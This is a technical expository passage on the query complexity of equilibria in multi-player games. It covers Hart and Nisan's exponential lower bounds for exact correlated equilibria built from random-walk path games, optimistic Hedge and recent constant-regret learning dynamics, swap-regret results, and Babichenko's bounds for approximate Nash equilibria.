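Regret-based dynamics work as long as the payoffs don't depend on which actions the players draw. The adversary breaks this condition by setting a profile's payoffs after seeing the profile. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) points out that an opponent who knew a learner's draws in advance could force high regret, just as an opponent can against a deterministic rule.

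Fixing the coin tosses in advance therefore doesn't help. Suppose a programmer stores a long table of random digits and runs the dynamics with those digits every time. The program is deterministic, so by Theorem A there is a game on which it fails unless it makes exponentially many queries. Each table has its own bad games, but in any given game at least half of all possible tables lead to an approximate equilibrium in a single run. A run that draws new random digits thus succeeds with probability at least one half, whatever the game.

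Mixed queries also protect a deterministic algorithm, because each answer averages the payoffs over all the profiles the players might draw. An adversary therefore can't make a few profiles bad and leave the rest undecided.

The bound is exponential in the number of players. For two players with m actions each, *Informational Bounds on Equilibria (a Survey)* (Babichenko, 2019) puts the number of queries that a deterministic algorithm needs to find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium between m and m², up to logarithmic factors. Randomised algorithms need about m. At the time of the survey, it was still open whether deterministic algorithms also need more queries than randomised ones in the two-player case.

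## Why exact equilibria need exponentially many queries even with randomness

The adversary argument behind Theorem A fails against randomized algorithms, because the adversary must choose the game before the algorithm makes its random choices. If a small error is allowed, randomness reduces the number of queries from exponential to logarithmic. Hart and Nisan's Theorem B shows that randomness gives no such help with exact equilibria in two-action games whose payoffs are integers with on the order of n bits. For any algorithm that finds an exact correlated equilibrium in every such game with probability at least ½, there is a game on which the expected sum of the number of queries and the size of the output's support is 2^Ω(n).

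### A corner that every exact equilibrium includes

Profiles are again the corners of an n-dimensional cube. The corner sum is the total, over all players, of what each would gain by switching alone at that corner. Its average under an exact correlated equilibrium is at most 0, so at least one corner in the support has a corner sum of 0 or less.

As in the proof of Theorem A, an algorithm can find this corner by querying the whole support. Theorem B therefore follows if randomised algorithms need exponentially many queries to find a corner with a non-positive sum.

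Since the corner sums of any game add up to 0 over the whole cube, one corner can have a very negative sum while every other corner has a sum of 1. Choosing that corner at random doesn't by itself make it hard to find, because the gains may lead straight to it. If the only player who gains by switching at every other corner is one whose switch leads one step closer, an algorithm can start anywhere, follow the gains and arrive after at most n queries. Hart and Nisan prevent this by making the gains lead along a single exponentially long path.

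### Games built from a path

Each step of the path moves along one edge of the cube, so it changes one player's action. The player who changes their action in step j gains j in payoff by doing so and would lose j by switching back. If the path uses an edge more than once, these amounts add up. A path that enters a corner in step j and leaves it in step j + 1 contributes −j + (j + 1) = 1 to the corner sum.

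With three players, the path 000, 001, 011, 010 has three steps. Player 3 gains 1 in the first, player 2 gains 2 in the second and player 3 gains 3 in the third.

| Corner | From the step in | From the step out | Corner sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | +1 | 1 |
| 001 | −1 | +2 | 1 |
| 011 | −2 | +3 | 1 |
| 010 | −3 | none | −3 |

In general, a corner's sum is the number of times the path visits it, except at the end of the path, where it is the number of earlier visits minus the number of steps. Hart and Nisan's formula for the end is too high by one and would give −2 in the example, but their proof only needs the sum there to be negative.

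The path in the table doesn't yet give a hard game because it misses the four corners where player 1 plays 1. The sums at those corners are 0, and always recommending 100 is an exact equilibrium in which nobody gains or loses by switching. The path must therefore visit every corner of the cube. It can continue through 110, 111, 101 and 100, which makes the sums 1 at the first seven corners and −7 at the last. Every exact equilibrium must then recommend 100 with positive probability.

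If the path takes an eighth step back to 000, the sum at 100 becomes −7 + 8 = 1 and the sum at 000 becomes 1 − 8 = −7. The end of the path, now 000, is no longer an equilibrium by itself, since player 3 gains 1 by switching there. But every exact equilibrium must give it a probability of at least 1/8, because the other corners have sums of 1 and the average can't exceed 0. In an n-player game, the same calculation requires a probability of only about 2⁻ⁿ. An approximate equilibrium can leave the end out with only a tiny error, so the construction doesn't obstruct regret-based dynamics.

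Hart and Nisan's hard games use a path in two parts. It first visits every corner once, in a fixed order that the algorithm may know in advance. It then continues as a random walk of

L = n·2^(n/3)

steps, each of which changes the action of one player picked uniformly at random. Only the final corner has a non-positive sum. When an algorithm queries a corner on the walk, the gains there reveal the number of the step, so it learns how many steps remain. It doesn't learn which players will change their actions in those steps.

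### From random games to randomised algorithms

Theorem B concerns a randomised algorithm on a fixed game, but the hard game is drawn at random. Yao's principle connects the two. If every deterministic algorithm that makes at most T queries finds the end of a random path with probability at most p, then so does every randomised algorithm with the same query limit, because it is a random choice among those deterministic algorithms. Since p bounds the randomised algorithm's average success probability over paths, there is at least one path on which it succeeds with probability at most p. So it is enough to show that every deterministic algorithm making at most T queries fails on almost all paths.

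Theorem B bounds the expected number of queries, so an algorithm might occasionally make far more queries than usual. If an algorithm makes C queries in expectation and we stop it whenever it exceeds 4C, we stop it at most a quarter of the time. An algorithm that succeeded with probability ½ therefore still succeeds with probability at least ¼.

### Hitting the path

A deterministic algorithm could look for the end of the walk by following it from the start, or by querying corners elsewhere in the hope of landing on a later part. Hart and Nisan analyse a game called "Hit the Path", which gives the algorithm, without using queries, most of what it could learn by following the walk.

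1. The algorithm knows the walk up to some corner and queries any corner of the cube.
2. If the walk visits the queried corner n² or more steps after the last known corner, the algorithm wins.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm learns the next n² corners of the walk and makes its next query.

With 60 players, each query reveals another 3,600 corners, whereas following the walk query by query reveals about one. An algorithm for the original problem can use "Hit the Path" to answer its queries. If a query doesn't win, the walk doesn't return to that corner after the stretch about to be revealed, so the part known by then determines all the gains there. (In Hart and Nisan's version, a win has to be at least n² + 1 steps ahead. This condition leaves out the last corner of each revealed stretch, where the next step is still unknown, but including it doesn't change the bound.) If the original algorithm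 finds the end before the revealed part reaches it, it has won "Hit the Path".

Winning is nearly a matter of luck because the position of a random walk on the cube soon becomes almost independent of where it started. In each step, a given player changes their action with probability 1/n. The probability that the player has their original action, minus the probability that they have the opposite one, is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2/n at each step. With 60 players, this difference is about 0.13 after 60 steps, so the player has their original action with a probability of about 57%. After 3,600 steps, the difference is about 10⁻⁵³. This is true of every player, and after n² steps the walk is almost equally likely to be at any corner that it can reach in that many steps.

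Parity is the only lasting effect of the walk's starting corner. Each step changes one player's action, so the number of players who play 1 alternates between even and odd. After an even number of steps, the walk can therefore be at only half of the corners, each with a probability of about 2/2ⁿ. Hart and Nisan use 1/2ⁿ, but the factor of 2 cancels in the total because any given guess can match the walk's position only at every second step.

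One query therefore hits one of the at most L remaining steps with a probability of about L/2ⁿ. After T queries, the probability of having won is at most about

T·L/2ⁿ = T·n·2^(−2n/3).

The free information reaches the end only after L/n² = 2^(n/3)/n queries. With fewer queries, the algorithm succeeds with probability at most about 2^(−n/3).

| Players | Profiles | Steps in the walk | Queries below which the bound holds | Chance of success, at most about |
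|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 63 million | 17,476 | 1 in a million |
| 90 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 97 billion | 12 million | 1 in a billion |
| 120 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 130 trillion | 9.2 billion | 1 in a trillion |

An algorithm that succeeds with probability ½ must therefore make at least 2^(n/3)/(4n) payoff queries on average. For 120 players this is about 2.3 billion queries, while the plain simulation of regret-based dynamics finds an equilibrium with an error of 0.1 after at most 4.7 million on average. The bound also holds for algorithms that succeed far less than half the time, as long as their success probability isn't exponentially small.

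### How long the walk should be

A longer walk takes longer to follow but is easier to hit by chance. Hart and Nisan's choice of length makes the probability of success exponentially small. If that probability only has to stay below ¼, the walk can have ½·n·2^(n/2) steps, and the same calculation raises the lower bound on the expected number of queries to 2^(n/2)/(8n). For 60 players, the bound rises from about 4,400 to about 2.2 million.

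Path games can't give a lower bound much above 2^(n/2), whatever the length of the walk. An algorithm can query 2^(n/2) random corners, pick the one furthest along the walk, and follow the walk from there. On average, about one of these corners falls within the last 2^(n/2) steps, so the algorithm needs roughly that many more queries to reach the end. A deterministic algorithm needs about 2ⁿ/(6n) queries in the worst case, so under the known lower bounds, randomness could halve the exponent but could not make the number of queries polynomial.

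Path games are easy with mixed queries. A few mixed queries determine the total of the corner sums over the half of the cube where player 1 plays 0, and this total is negative exactly when the path ends in that half. Fixing one player's action at a time in this way, as Jiang and Leyton-Brown's algorithm does, finds the end of the path after n rounds. With pure queries, computing the first total requires querying half the cube.

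### Why higher precision doesn't help

When payoffs are whole numbers, an approximate equilibrium that is accurate enough contains the information needed to find an exact one. One could therefore run regret-based dynamics until the error is small enough and then round the result, but Hart and Nisan point out that this requires exponentially high precision.

Theorem B also holds, with the same proof, for approximate equilibria with an error of 2^(−3n). Let M be the largest payoff in a path game. Dividing all payoffs by M puts them between 0 and 1 and makes every corner sum except the last at least 1/M. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, the players' 2n gains from committing to 0 or to 1 add up to at most 2nε, so the average corner sum is at most 2nε. If ε is below 1/(2nM), the support must contain the end of the path, just as in an exact equilibrium. An error of 2^(−3n) is small enough because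 M is at most the sum of all the step numbers, which is less than 2^(2n) for six or more players.

Regret-based dynamics need on the order of 1/ε² rounds to reach an error of ε. An error of 2⁻ⁿ, which is still larger than the proof requires, would take about 2^(2n) rounds, the square of the number of profiles in the game. Reading the whole payoff table and solving the linear program would be far quicker.

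Solving a linear program for the best probabilities on the profiles a short run visited doesn't work either. If those profiles don't include the end of the path, no probabilities on them give an exact equilibrium. Methods that drop profiles from an approximate solution and then compute exact probabilities must start with the right profiles, and a run with few queries almost never finds them on these games.

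The bound for tiny errors also implies that no algorithm with pure queries can match the repaired ellipsoid method, which halves its error with modest extra work. If an algorithm with pure queries needed only polynomially many queries in n and log(1/ε), then at ε = 2^(−3n) it would need only polynomially many in n, because log₂(1/ε) = 3n. Theorem B rules this out.

The same games also give a lower bound for larger errors. Suppose we add n − k idle players, whose actions affect nobody and who always get 0, to a hard k-player game. An algorithm for n players then also solves the k-player game, so at ε = 2^(−3k) it needs at least 2^(k/3)/(4k) queries in expectation. In terms of ε, this bound is about (1/ε)^(1/9), up to a logarithmic factor, for every ε down to 2^(−3n). The exponent 1/9 is crude, but the bound shows that the number of queries must grow at least as fast as some power of 1/ε. With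 regret-based dynamics, it grows as (1/ε)^2.

Babichenko notes that the problem is still easy for two-action games when the error ε is as small as one over a polynomial in n, since the number of queries the dynamics use is polynomial in 1/ε. The problem becomes hard once 1/ε grows faster than every polynomial in n.

### Games with small payoffs

Like the deterministic bound for exact equilibria, Theorem B relies on an exponentially large range of payoffs. Hart and Nisan's open question about payoffs of 0 or 1 extends to all payoffs with far fewer than n binary digits.

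Their proof can't settle the case where every payoff is 0 or 1, because corners with non-positive sums are then common. A corner sum is at least −n, and every positive corner sum is at least 1. Since the sums add up to 0, at least one corner in n + 1 has a non-positive sum. With 60 players, random queries find such a corner after at most 61 tries on average. Finding one doesn't give an equilibrium, but a proof can't rely on it being hard to find. If payoffs have b digits, the same reasoning gives at least one such corner in about n·2^b, so random queries find one quickly whenever b is of order log n or less.

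Adding idle players again extends the theorem to the cases in between. A hard game for k players needs payoffs of at most 2k digits, so payoffs with b digits allow a hard game for b/2 players, and the expected number of queries is at least 2^(b/6)/(2b). With √n digits, this bound grows faster than any polynomial in n. It is unknown whether the number of queries is still exponential in n with fewer digits, and whether exact equilibria are hard to find at all when payoffs have only a few digits.

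A proof for small payoffs would have to use some other property of exact equilibria. It might use the more general search problem that Babichenko and Barman describe, in which each player's gain has its own weight. If the weights differ enormously, small payoffs may hide a rare corner as large ones do here.

### Algorithms with long outputs

The proof of Theorem B does not cover algorithms that return a short description of a distribution over exponentially many profiles, because the reduction queries every profile in the support.

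In a path game, the players come very close to an exact equilibrium if each tosses a fair coin. Each player alternates along the path between switching from 0 to 1 and switching back, so their total gain from committing to one action is a sum of increasing step numbers with alternating signs. This sum is at most the last step number, which is about 2ⁿ. Averaged over the 2ⁿ corners, the gain is at most about 1, while some payoffs are at least about 2ⁿ/n. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most about n/2ⁿ, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for 60 players, and the algorithm needs no queries to achieve it. The result is still not an exact equilibrium, because an alternating sum of increasing numbers is never 0, so every player strictly gains from one of the two commitments.

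Hart and Nisan show that long outputs don't help algorithms that never make a mistake. Once its coin tosses are fixed, such an algorithm is deterministic and right in every game, so their conversion of compact outputs into short lists works here too. For an exact algorithm, the list's error is of the same order as the factor α that scales down the payoffs, so Theorem B applies to the list if α is exponentially small.

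The conversion fails for algorithms that may be wrong up to half the time. It requires the output to be right in every game that agrees with the answers so far, but a particular series of coin tosses may make the algorithm fail in some of those games. Hart and Nisan conjecture that these algorithms also need exponentially many queries.

As of November 2026, no published work appears to have answered either this question or the one about small payoffs. Babichenko's 2019 survey lists exact correlated equilibria as hard for randomised algorithms, but it allows payoffs whose number of digits is polynomial in n, and neither question is among its open problems. *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021) extends the deterministic bound. It shows that for any fixed number m of actions and any ε below (m − 1)/m, deterministic algorithms need 2^Ω(n) queries to find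 an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium. At ε = (m − 1)/m, uniform play is already such an equilibrium. The proof uses a generalised version of matching pennies in which every approximate equilibrium has a large support. An algorithm that makes few queries must therefore put substantial probability on profiles it hasn't queried, and the payoffs there can make its output wrong.

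## Faster dynamics when players see expected payoffs

The exponential lower bounds of Theorems A and B apply to algorithms that query one pure profile at a time. If queries return expected payoffs instead, players who follow a deterministic rule can reach an approximate equilibrium, and in fewer rounds than Hedge when the error must be small. Over T rounds, Hedge's error falls like 1/√T, while the error of the best rules as of 2026 falls like 1/T.

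In each round, every player picks probabilities for their m actions and then learns each action's expected payoff against the others' probabilities, without anyone drawing an action. All the players follow the same rule, which is called self-play. The record of play is the average of the T product distributions that the players used. Ha (2026) points out in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* that this average's error as a coarse correlated equilibrium is exactly the largest total regret of any player, divided by T. If no player's total regret ever exceeds a constant C, then C/ε rounds are enough for an error of ε. With Hedge's bound of 2√(T ln m) on total regret, 4 ln m/ε² rounds are enough.

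### Why self-play is predictable

An adversary can set every payoff by a coin toss in every round, so the last round gives no information about the next, and no rule can keep total regret below the order of √T. But in a fixed game, an action's expected payoff changes only when the other players change their probabilities. A Hedge player with learning rate η moves at most about η of their probability per round, so in a game with n players an action's expected payoff changes by at most about (n − 1)η. With fifty players and η = 0.0001, that is about 0.005, so the latest expected payoff is a good forecast of the next one.

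Optimistic Hedge, which Alexander Rakhlin and Karthik Sridharan introduced in 2013, uses this forecast. Let U(k) be the total that action k would have earned so far and u(k) what it would have earned in the latest round. The player chooses k with probability proportional to

e^(η[U(k) + u(k)]),

so the latest payoff counts twice. Suppose two actions have totals of 30 and 31, and the latest round paid 0.9 and 0.2. Hedge compares 30 with 31. Optimistic Hedge compares 30.9 with 31.2, so it has already moved most of the way towards treating the two as equal.

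Self-play by itself doesn't lower the regret. Xi Chen and Binghui Peng showed in 2020 that if two players both use plain Hedge with the same fixed learning rate, at least one of them has a regret of order √T in some games. In zero-sum games, the current probabilities of Hedge players can circle the equilibrium or move away from it, while those of optimistic Hedge players converge to it if it is unique.

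### From T^(1/4) to a constant

The analysis starts from an inequality that Vasilis Syrgkanis and colleagues introduced in 2015. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, use a version that holds for any η up to 1/8:

total regret ≤ (ln m)/η + (2η/3)·D − (η/3)·V.

V is the variance of the actions' payoffs under the player's own probabilities, summed over all rounds. D is the same sum for the changes in payoffs from one round to the next, so it measures how wrong the forecasts were. If D exceeds V/2 by at most a constant, the regret is bounded however long play lasts.

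Payoffs change by at most about nη per round, so D is at most about n²η²T. Dropping V then gives a crude regret bound of order (ln m)/η + n²η³T. With η = 1/(√n·T^(1/4)), both terms are at most of order √n·log m·T^(1/4), the bound Syrgkanis and colleagues proved.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich used V in 2021 to replace T^(1/4) with log⁴ T. They looked at the differences between successive payoffs, the differences between those differences, and so on. For small η, each further difference is smaller by a factor of about nη, apart from factors that depend on its order. A sequence with tiny high-order differences looks like a low-degree polynomial over a short window, and such a polynomial can't change quickly without being large, so D must be small compared with V. *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026), also by Ha, lowered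 log⁴ T to log T.

*Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, August 2026) removed T from the regret bound altogether. *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) did the same independently within weeks. Both methods forecast payoffs from many past rounds, much as one might extend a curve using its slope and curvature as well as its height. With n players, doing this directly can amplify an oscillation by a factor of up to 2ⁿ. Liu and colleagues smooth the past payoffs with moving averages, which limits the factor to at most e, about 2.7. Abbadi and colleagues use differences up to order n + 1. In their expansion, each error term that they can't yet control must involve a new player, so no such terms remain once all n players have appeared.

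Soleymani and Piliouras then showed that the latest payoff alone is enough. They start from the external version of regret matching and multiply each action's weight by a correction that depends on its latest payoff. *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) reached the same order in November by changing only the learning rate of optimistic Hedge. The table leaves out constant factors.

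| Source | Bound on each player's total external regret |
|---|---|
| Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2015 | √n · log m · T^(1/4) |
| Daskalakis and colleagues, 2021 | n · log m · log⁴ T |
| *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* | √n · log m · log T |
| Liu and colleagues | n²¹ · log⁴ m |
| Abbadi and colleagues | n³ · log² m |
| Soleymani and Piliouras | √n · log m |
| Ha and Luo | √n · log m |

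The improvement from n to √n comes from measuring the players' movements differently. A player's payoffs depend on what all the others do, and the usual argument adds up the others' movements and squares the sum, which introduces a factor of n. Soleymani and Piliouras use the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. The squared distance between two product distributions is at most the sum of the players' squared distances, so this factor doesn't arise.

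### When a fixed learning rate fails

Optimistic Hedge with a fixed learning rate isn't among the table's constant bounds, although Ha proved that its regret is also bounded independently of T if the rate is small enough. His proof gives no formula for the constant. Dagan and colleagues found that with two players, a rate proportional to 1/m keeps the regret at O(m log m). They also found that with three or more players, there are games in which some player's regret is 2^Ω(nm) for every fixed rate up to an absolute constant. Unless the rate is exponentially small, that player's regret grows in proportion to T.

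Optimistic Hedge forecasts that each payoff will repeat the last one, and in these games that forecast can be poor enough to make regret grow. Suppose a player's payoffs oscillate slightly, advancing through their cycle by an angle ω each round. The player's regret then changes at a rate proportional to ½ − cos ω. If a cycle takes twelve rounds, ω is 30° and ½ − cos ω is −0.37, so regret falls. If it takes six rounds, the rate is zero. If it takes four, ω is 90° and the last payoff contains no information about the next one, so regret rises, with ½ − cos ω equal to 0.5.

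Players with a small learning rate η move slowly and can only produce slow oscillations directly. Dagan and colleagues speed these up with a cascade of blocks of eight actions, each oscillating twice as fast as the block before. Getting from a frequency of about η to a cycle of four rounds takes about log₂(1/η) blocks, or ten blocks and eighty actions for η = 0.001. A third player watches the fast cycle and accumulates regret. When the learning rate is too small for this construction, a player can still have a regret of (ln m)/η − 1, even if payoffs never change, because it is slow to find the best action.

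The trap doesn't work with two players. Player 2's payoffs change only when player 1 changes strategy, and player 1 does so only when their own payoffs differ across actions. Those differences lead to forecast errors, but they also increase V enough to offset the errors.

### An adaptive learning rate

Ha and Luo's rule avoids the exponential bound by slowing a player down when their regret becomes large in either direction. It replaces η with an inverse learning rate β, so a larger β means slower learning. After each round, the player does the following.

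1. Add the latest payoffs to the totals U(k), and add the player's own expected payoff to a running total P.
2. Compute the soft regret, R = β·ln[(1/m) Σₖ e^(U(k)/β)] − P.
3. Set the new β to √(β₀² + (R/Λ)²), where β₀ = 128√n and Λ = 16(1 + ln m).
4. Play each action k with probability proportional to e^([U(k) + u(k)]/β).

The first term of R is a smoothed version of the best action's total. It is never larger than that total and at most β ln m smaller, so the soft regret lies between the ordinary regret and the ordinary regret minus β ln m.

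With four players and two actions each, β₀ is 256 and Λ is about 27. A player with a soft regret of −7,000 has a β of about 364. At −70,000, β is about 2,600, and the player moves about ten times slower than at the start. A player with a soft regret of −7,000 has earned thousands more than any fixed action would have, by switching at the right moments. The dynamics slow this player down even though they are doing well, because their quick moves make everyone else's payoffs hard to predict, and because their large negative regret can cancel someone else's large positive regret in a sum over all players. This cancellation was the main obstacle to turning bounds on the sum of regrets into bounds for each player.

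The proof works with the ratio of R to the new β. Since β is at least |R|/Λ, this ratio always lies between −Λ and Λ, however well or badly the player does. It satisfies an inequality like the one for optimistic Hedge, in which forecast errors raise it and differences between the actions' payoffs lower it. Rounds in which the player is learning slowly count for less. Ha and Luo show that when everyone uses the rule, the ratio never gets above a fixed fraction α of Λ. Substituting the formula for β turns this into

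R ≤ β₀Λ·α/√(1 − α²).

If α were 0.6, for instance, the soft regret would be at most ¾β₀Λ. β₀Λ is of order √n·log m, as is the ordinary regret, which Ha and Luo bound by 5120·√n·ln m.

The rule fails if step 3 uses the ordinary regret. Hedge always gives some probability to bad actions, and their losses raise the regret. The player then slows down, keeps playing the bad actions for longer, and loses more. Ha and Luo prove that this loop can make the regret grow in proportion to T. The soft regret avoids this loop because it compares the player with a smoothed strategy that also gives bad actions some probability.

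Ha and Luo's rule keeps regret at order √(T log m) when the opponents behave arbitrarily, as does a version of Soleymani and Piliouras's rule with a safeguard on the learning rate. Ha and Luo's rule also works in extensive-form games without listing all the plans, because it keeps Hedge's exponential weights.

The constants are large enough to matter. Soleymani and Piliouras bound the regret by 96·√n·(2 + ln m). For fifty players with two actions each, the bounds require the following numbers of rounds, and each round uses up to 100 mixed queries.

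| Error ε | Hedge | Soleymani and Piliouras | Ha and Luo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 278 | 18,300 | 251,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.8 million | 1.8 million | 25 million |
| 0.00001 | 28 billion | 183 million | 2.5 billion |

Hedge has the best guarantee until the error has to be below about 0.0015.

### A lower bound for every deterministic rule

A constant total regret still has to grow with the number of actions. Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, considers two-player zero-sum games in which both players have m actions and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. For every deterministic pair of learning rules, there is a game in which at least one player's regret after T rounds is at least

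(1/24)·min{T, log₂ m}.

This is the same order as the upper bound for optimistic Hedge, whose regret in zero-sum games is of order log m. The bound holds even if the players also see each other's probabilities and payoffs.

As in the proof of Theorem A, an adversary builds the game while the rules run. After the players choose their probabilities in each round, the adversary adds a matrix to the payoff table. This matrix gives an expected payoff of 0 against every strategy the players have used before, so their earlier observations stay correct. For each player, the adversary also keeps out of reach one action that would have done better. Each round leaves only about half of the remaining actions usable for this, so the adversary runs out after roughly log₂ m rounds. For a million actions, the lower bound on regret is only 0.83.

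Tsuchiya also derives a bound for algorithms that don't simulate learning. To find an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of at most 1/12, a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of log m products of the payoff table with a mixed strategy. Each product gives the expected payoff of each of one player's actions, which is what a player observes in one round.

### Correlated equilibria at the same speed

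Correlated equilibria require players to have low swap regret, whereas low external regret is enough for coarse correlated equilibria. Since 2021, the main improvements in how external regret depends on T have been extended to swap regret within about a year. Chen and Peng's 2020 method reached an error of order T^(−3/4). *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* (2021) improved this to 1/T, up to powers of log T. *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2022) then reduced total swap regret from order log⁴ T to log T, while keeping it at order √T against arbitrary opponents.

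In August 2026, Taira Tsuchiya reduced the regret bound's dependence on T from log T to its square root, and in September Tung Mai removed the dependence on T. Mai's bound on total swap regret is polynomial in n and m, as Pollatos and Marchesi (2026) describe in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*. So for a game of fixed size, reaching an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε.

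Running a constant-regret rule in each of the m copies of Blum and Mansour's method does not give this result, because the stationary distribution that mixes the copies' proposals also scales the payoffs each copy receives. A change in any one copy therefore changes the payoffs all the others observe, even if the opponents' strategies stay fixed. Mai's rule forecasts, on two time scales, each action's gain from deviating, and his analysis accounts for the movement of the stationary distribution. A variant keeps swap regret at order √(Tm log m) against arbitrary opponents.

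The record of T rounds is a mixture of T product distributions, so the lower bound of order log² m/ε⁴ on lists of pure profiles doesn't apply to it.

A bound polynomial in m doesn't help in extensive-form games, where m counts complete plans. Pollatos and Marchesi therefore allow only deviations that are linear functions of a player's strategy, and obtain regret of order n²M⁴ log T, where M is the largest number of complete sequences of moves that any player has.

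In their example, a student is either good or bad and sends one of two signals to a professor. The mediator tosses a separate coin to pick each type's signal, and tells the professor to accept students who send the good type's signal. A bad student who knows only their own recommendation is accepted half the time whether they obey or switch. But a bad student who can ask the mediator what a good student should send can send that signal and always be accepted. Linear deviations include this deviation, which earlier logarithmic bounds did not cover.

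### Simulating expected payoffs with pure queries

These rules are deterministic, and for external regret they reach an error of ε within C/ε rounds, where C is polynomial in n and log m. This doesn't contradict Theorem A, because each observation is a mixed query, and answering one exactly can take exponentially many pure queries. In polymatrix or congestion games, an algorithm can calculate expected payoffs from the game's short description, so the rules become fast deterministic algorithms. The number of steps in the repaired ellipsoid method grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, but each step takes much more computation.

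With pure queries, an algorithm has to estimate expected payoffs from sampled profiles, so it is no longer deterministic. As in Goldberg and Roth's algorithm, it can make every estimate accurate to within ε/4 with on the order of 1/ε² samples per round. Over on the order of 1/ε rounds, the total number of samples grows like 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for the plain simulation of Hedge or regret matching.

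For fifty players with two actions each and ε = 0.1, Soleymani and Piliouras's bound gives about 36,600 rounds if learning may contribute half of the error. Each round needs about 13,200 sampled profiles, each requiring 100 payoff look-ups. The total is 48 billion look-ups, compared with at most 1.7 million for the plain simulation. Halving the error multiplies the number of look-ups by eight for the fast rule and by four for the plain simulation.

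This calculation assumes that the estimation errors never cancel. If each round uses fresh samples, the errors partly cancel over time, and the average error after T rounds of s samples is about 1/√(Ts). With 1/ε rounds, about 1/ε samples per round are enough, so the total is again of order 1/ε². The fast rules might then reduce the number of rounds but not the number of queries, which helps if an algorithm can make many queries in parallel. The constant-regret theorems don't prove this reduction in rounds, because they assume exact expectations.

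No algorithm that lists the profiles in its output can improve much on 1/ε². Balko and colleagues proved that some two-action games have no ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium on fewer than about log n/(ε² log(1/ε)) profiles, and the running time includes the time to list them.

Abbadi and colleagues note that when players don't see exact expected payoffs, standard lower bounds rule out constant regret except in very special cases. A player who sees only the payoff they received can guarantee regret of order √(Tm log m) against arbitrary opponents. Each round takes one pure query for all the players together, and bringing a given player's expected average regret down to ε takes on the order of m log m/ε² rounds. Unlike Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's convergence result for the reinforcement procedure, this guarantee has a rate, but its dependence on ε is the same as Hedge's.

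The fast rates also depend on every player following the rule, a condition Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2024) call the honest regime. Their paper *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* studies how the rates degrade when players deviate or when something corrupts the payoffs they observe. A simulation can make every player follow the rule, but its payoff estimates still contain sampling noise.

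## Nash equilibria and restricted correlated equilibria under the same queries

A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players randomise independently. Each player's best substitute is then the same for every recommended action, so external and swap regret are equal. If this regret is at most ε for every player, their strategies form an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium.

Regret-based dynamics don't find a Nash equilibrium in general, because averaging over the rounds correlates the players' actions. Every approximate Nash equilibrium is also an approximate correlated equilibrium, so Hart and Nisan's lower bound for deterministic algorithms applies to Nash equilibria too. Hart and Nisan left open whether randomised algorithms could find approximate Nash equilibria with few queries.

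### Exponentially many queries, even with randomness

Babichenko's *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018, first circulated in 2013) proves that, for a small constant ε, any randomised algorithm needs 2^Ω(n) pure queries to find an ε-well-supported Nash equilibrium, even in two-action games. In such an equilibrium, every action that a player sometimes uses has a payoff within ε of the player's best. For ordinary approximate Nash equilibria, the proof covers only errors of order 1/n. Chen, Cheng and Tang (2015), in *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved a bound of 2^Ω(n/log n) for constant ε, and Aviad Rubinstein improved it to 2^Ω(n) in 2016. Rubinstein's bound holds even if a constant fraction of the players may have regret above ε.

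The constants in Babichenko's bound are poor. In two-action games, the bound doubles only with every 22,170 additional players and requires ε below about 10⁻⁷. With 3,609 actions per player, it doubles with every six additional players. The fair coin tosses that solve two-action games at ε = ½ without queries are also an approximate Nash equilibrium. As of 2019, Babichenko knew of no algorithm for small constant ε that improves on reading all 2ⁿ profiles.

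Checking a proposed Nash equilibrium takes relatively few queries if a small error is acceptable. One samples profiles from the players' strategies and queries the payoff of each player's alternative actions against the others' sampled actions. For fifty players with two actions each, about 7,900 samples and 400,000 queries suffice to estimate every player's regret to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. The hard part is therefore finding the equilibrium, as it is for exact correlated equilibria.

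### Hiding a fixed point

The proof starts from a path on the corners of the n-dimensional cube, as in Theorem B. There, only an exact equilibrium has to reveal the end of the path. Babichenko turns the path into a continuous function so that an approximate equilibrium with constant error must reveal the end too.

A fixed point of a function f is a point x with f(x) = x. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from the solid cube [0,1]ⁿ to itself has one. In 1989 Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis showed how to build such a function from a path that never visits a corner twice. If we draw an arrow from every point x to f(x), the arrows near the path follow it, and they become short only around its last corner.

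- Moving x by some distance moves f(x) by at most 79 times as much, where distance means the largest change in any coordinate.
- Everywhere outside a small region around the end of the path, f changes at least one coordinate by 1/88 or more.
- The value of f at a point depends only on whether the path visits the nearby corner and, if so, on the steps into and out of it.

Computing f at one point therefore takes one query about the path, and any approximate fixed point is enough to locate the end of the path. Babichenko generates the path by taking a random walk of 2^(n/3) steps and cutting out its loops. By an argument like Hart and Nisan's "Hit the Path", an algorithm that makes fewer than 2^(n/3)/n⁴ queries finds the end with probability at most 3 · 2^(−n/3).

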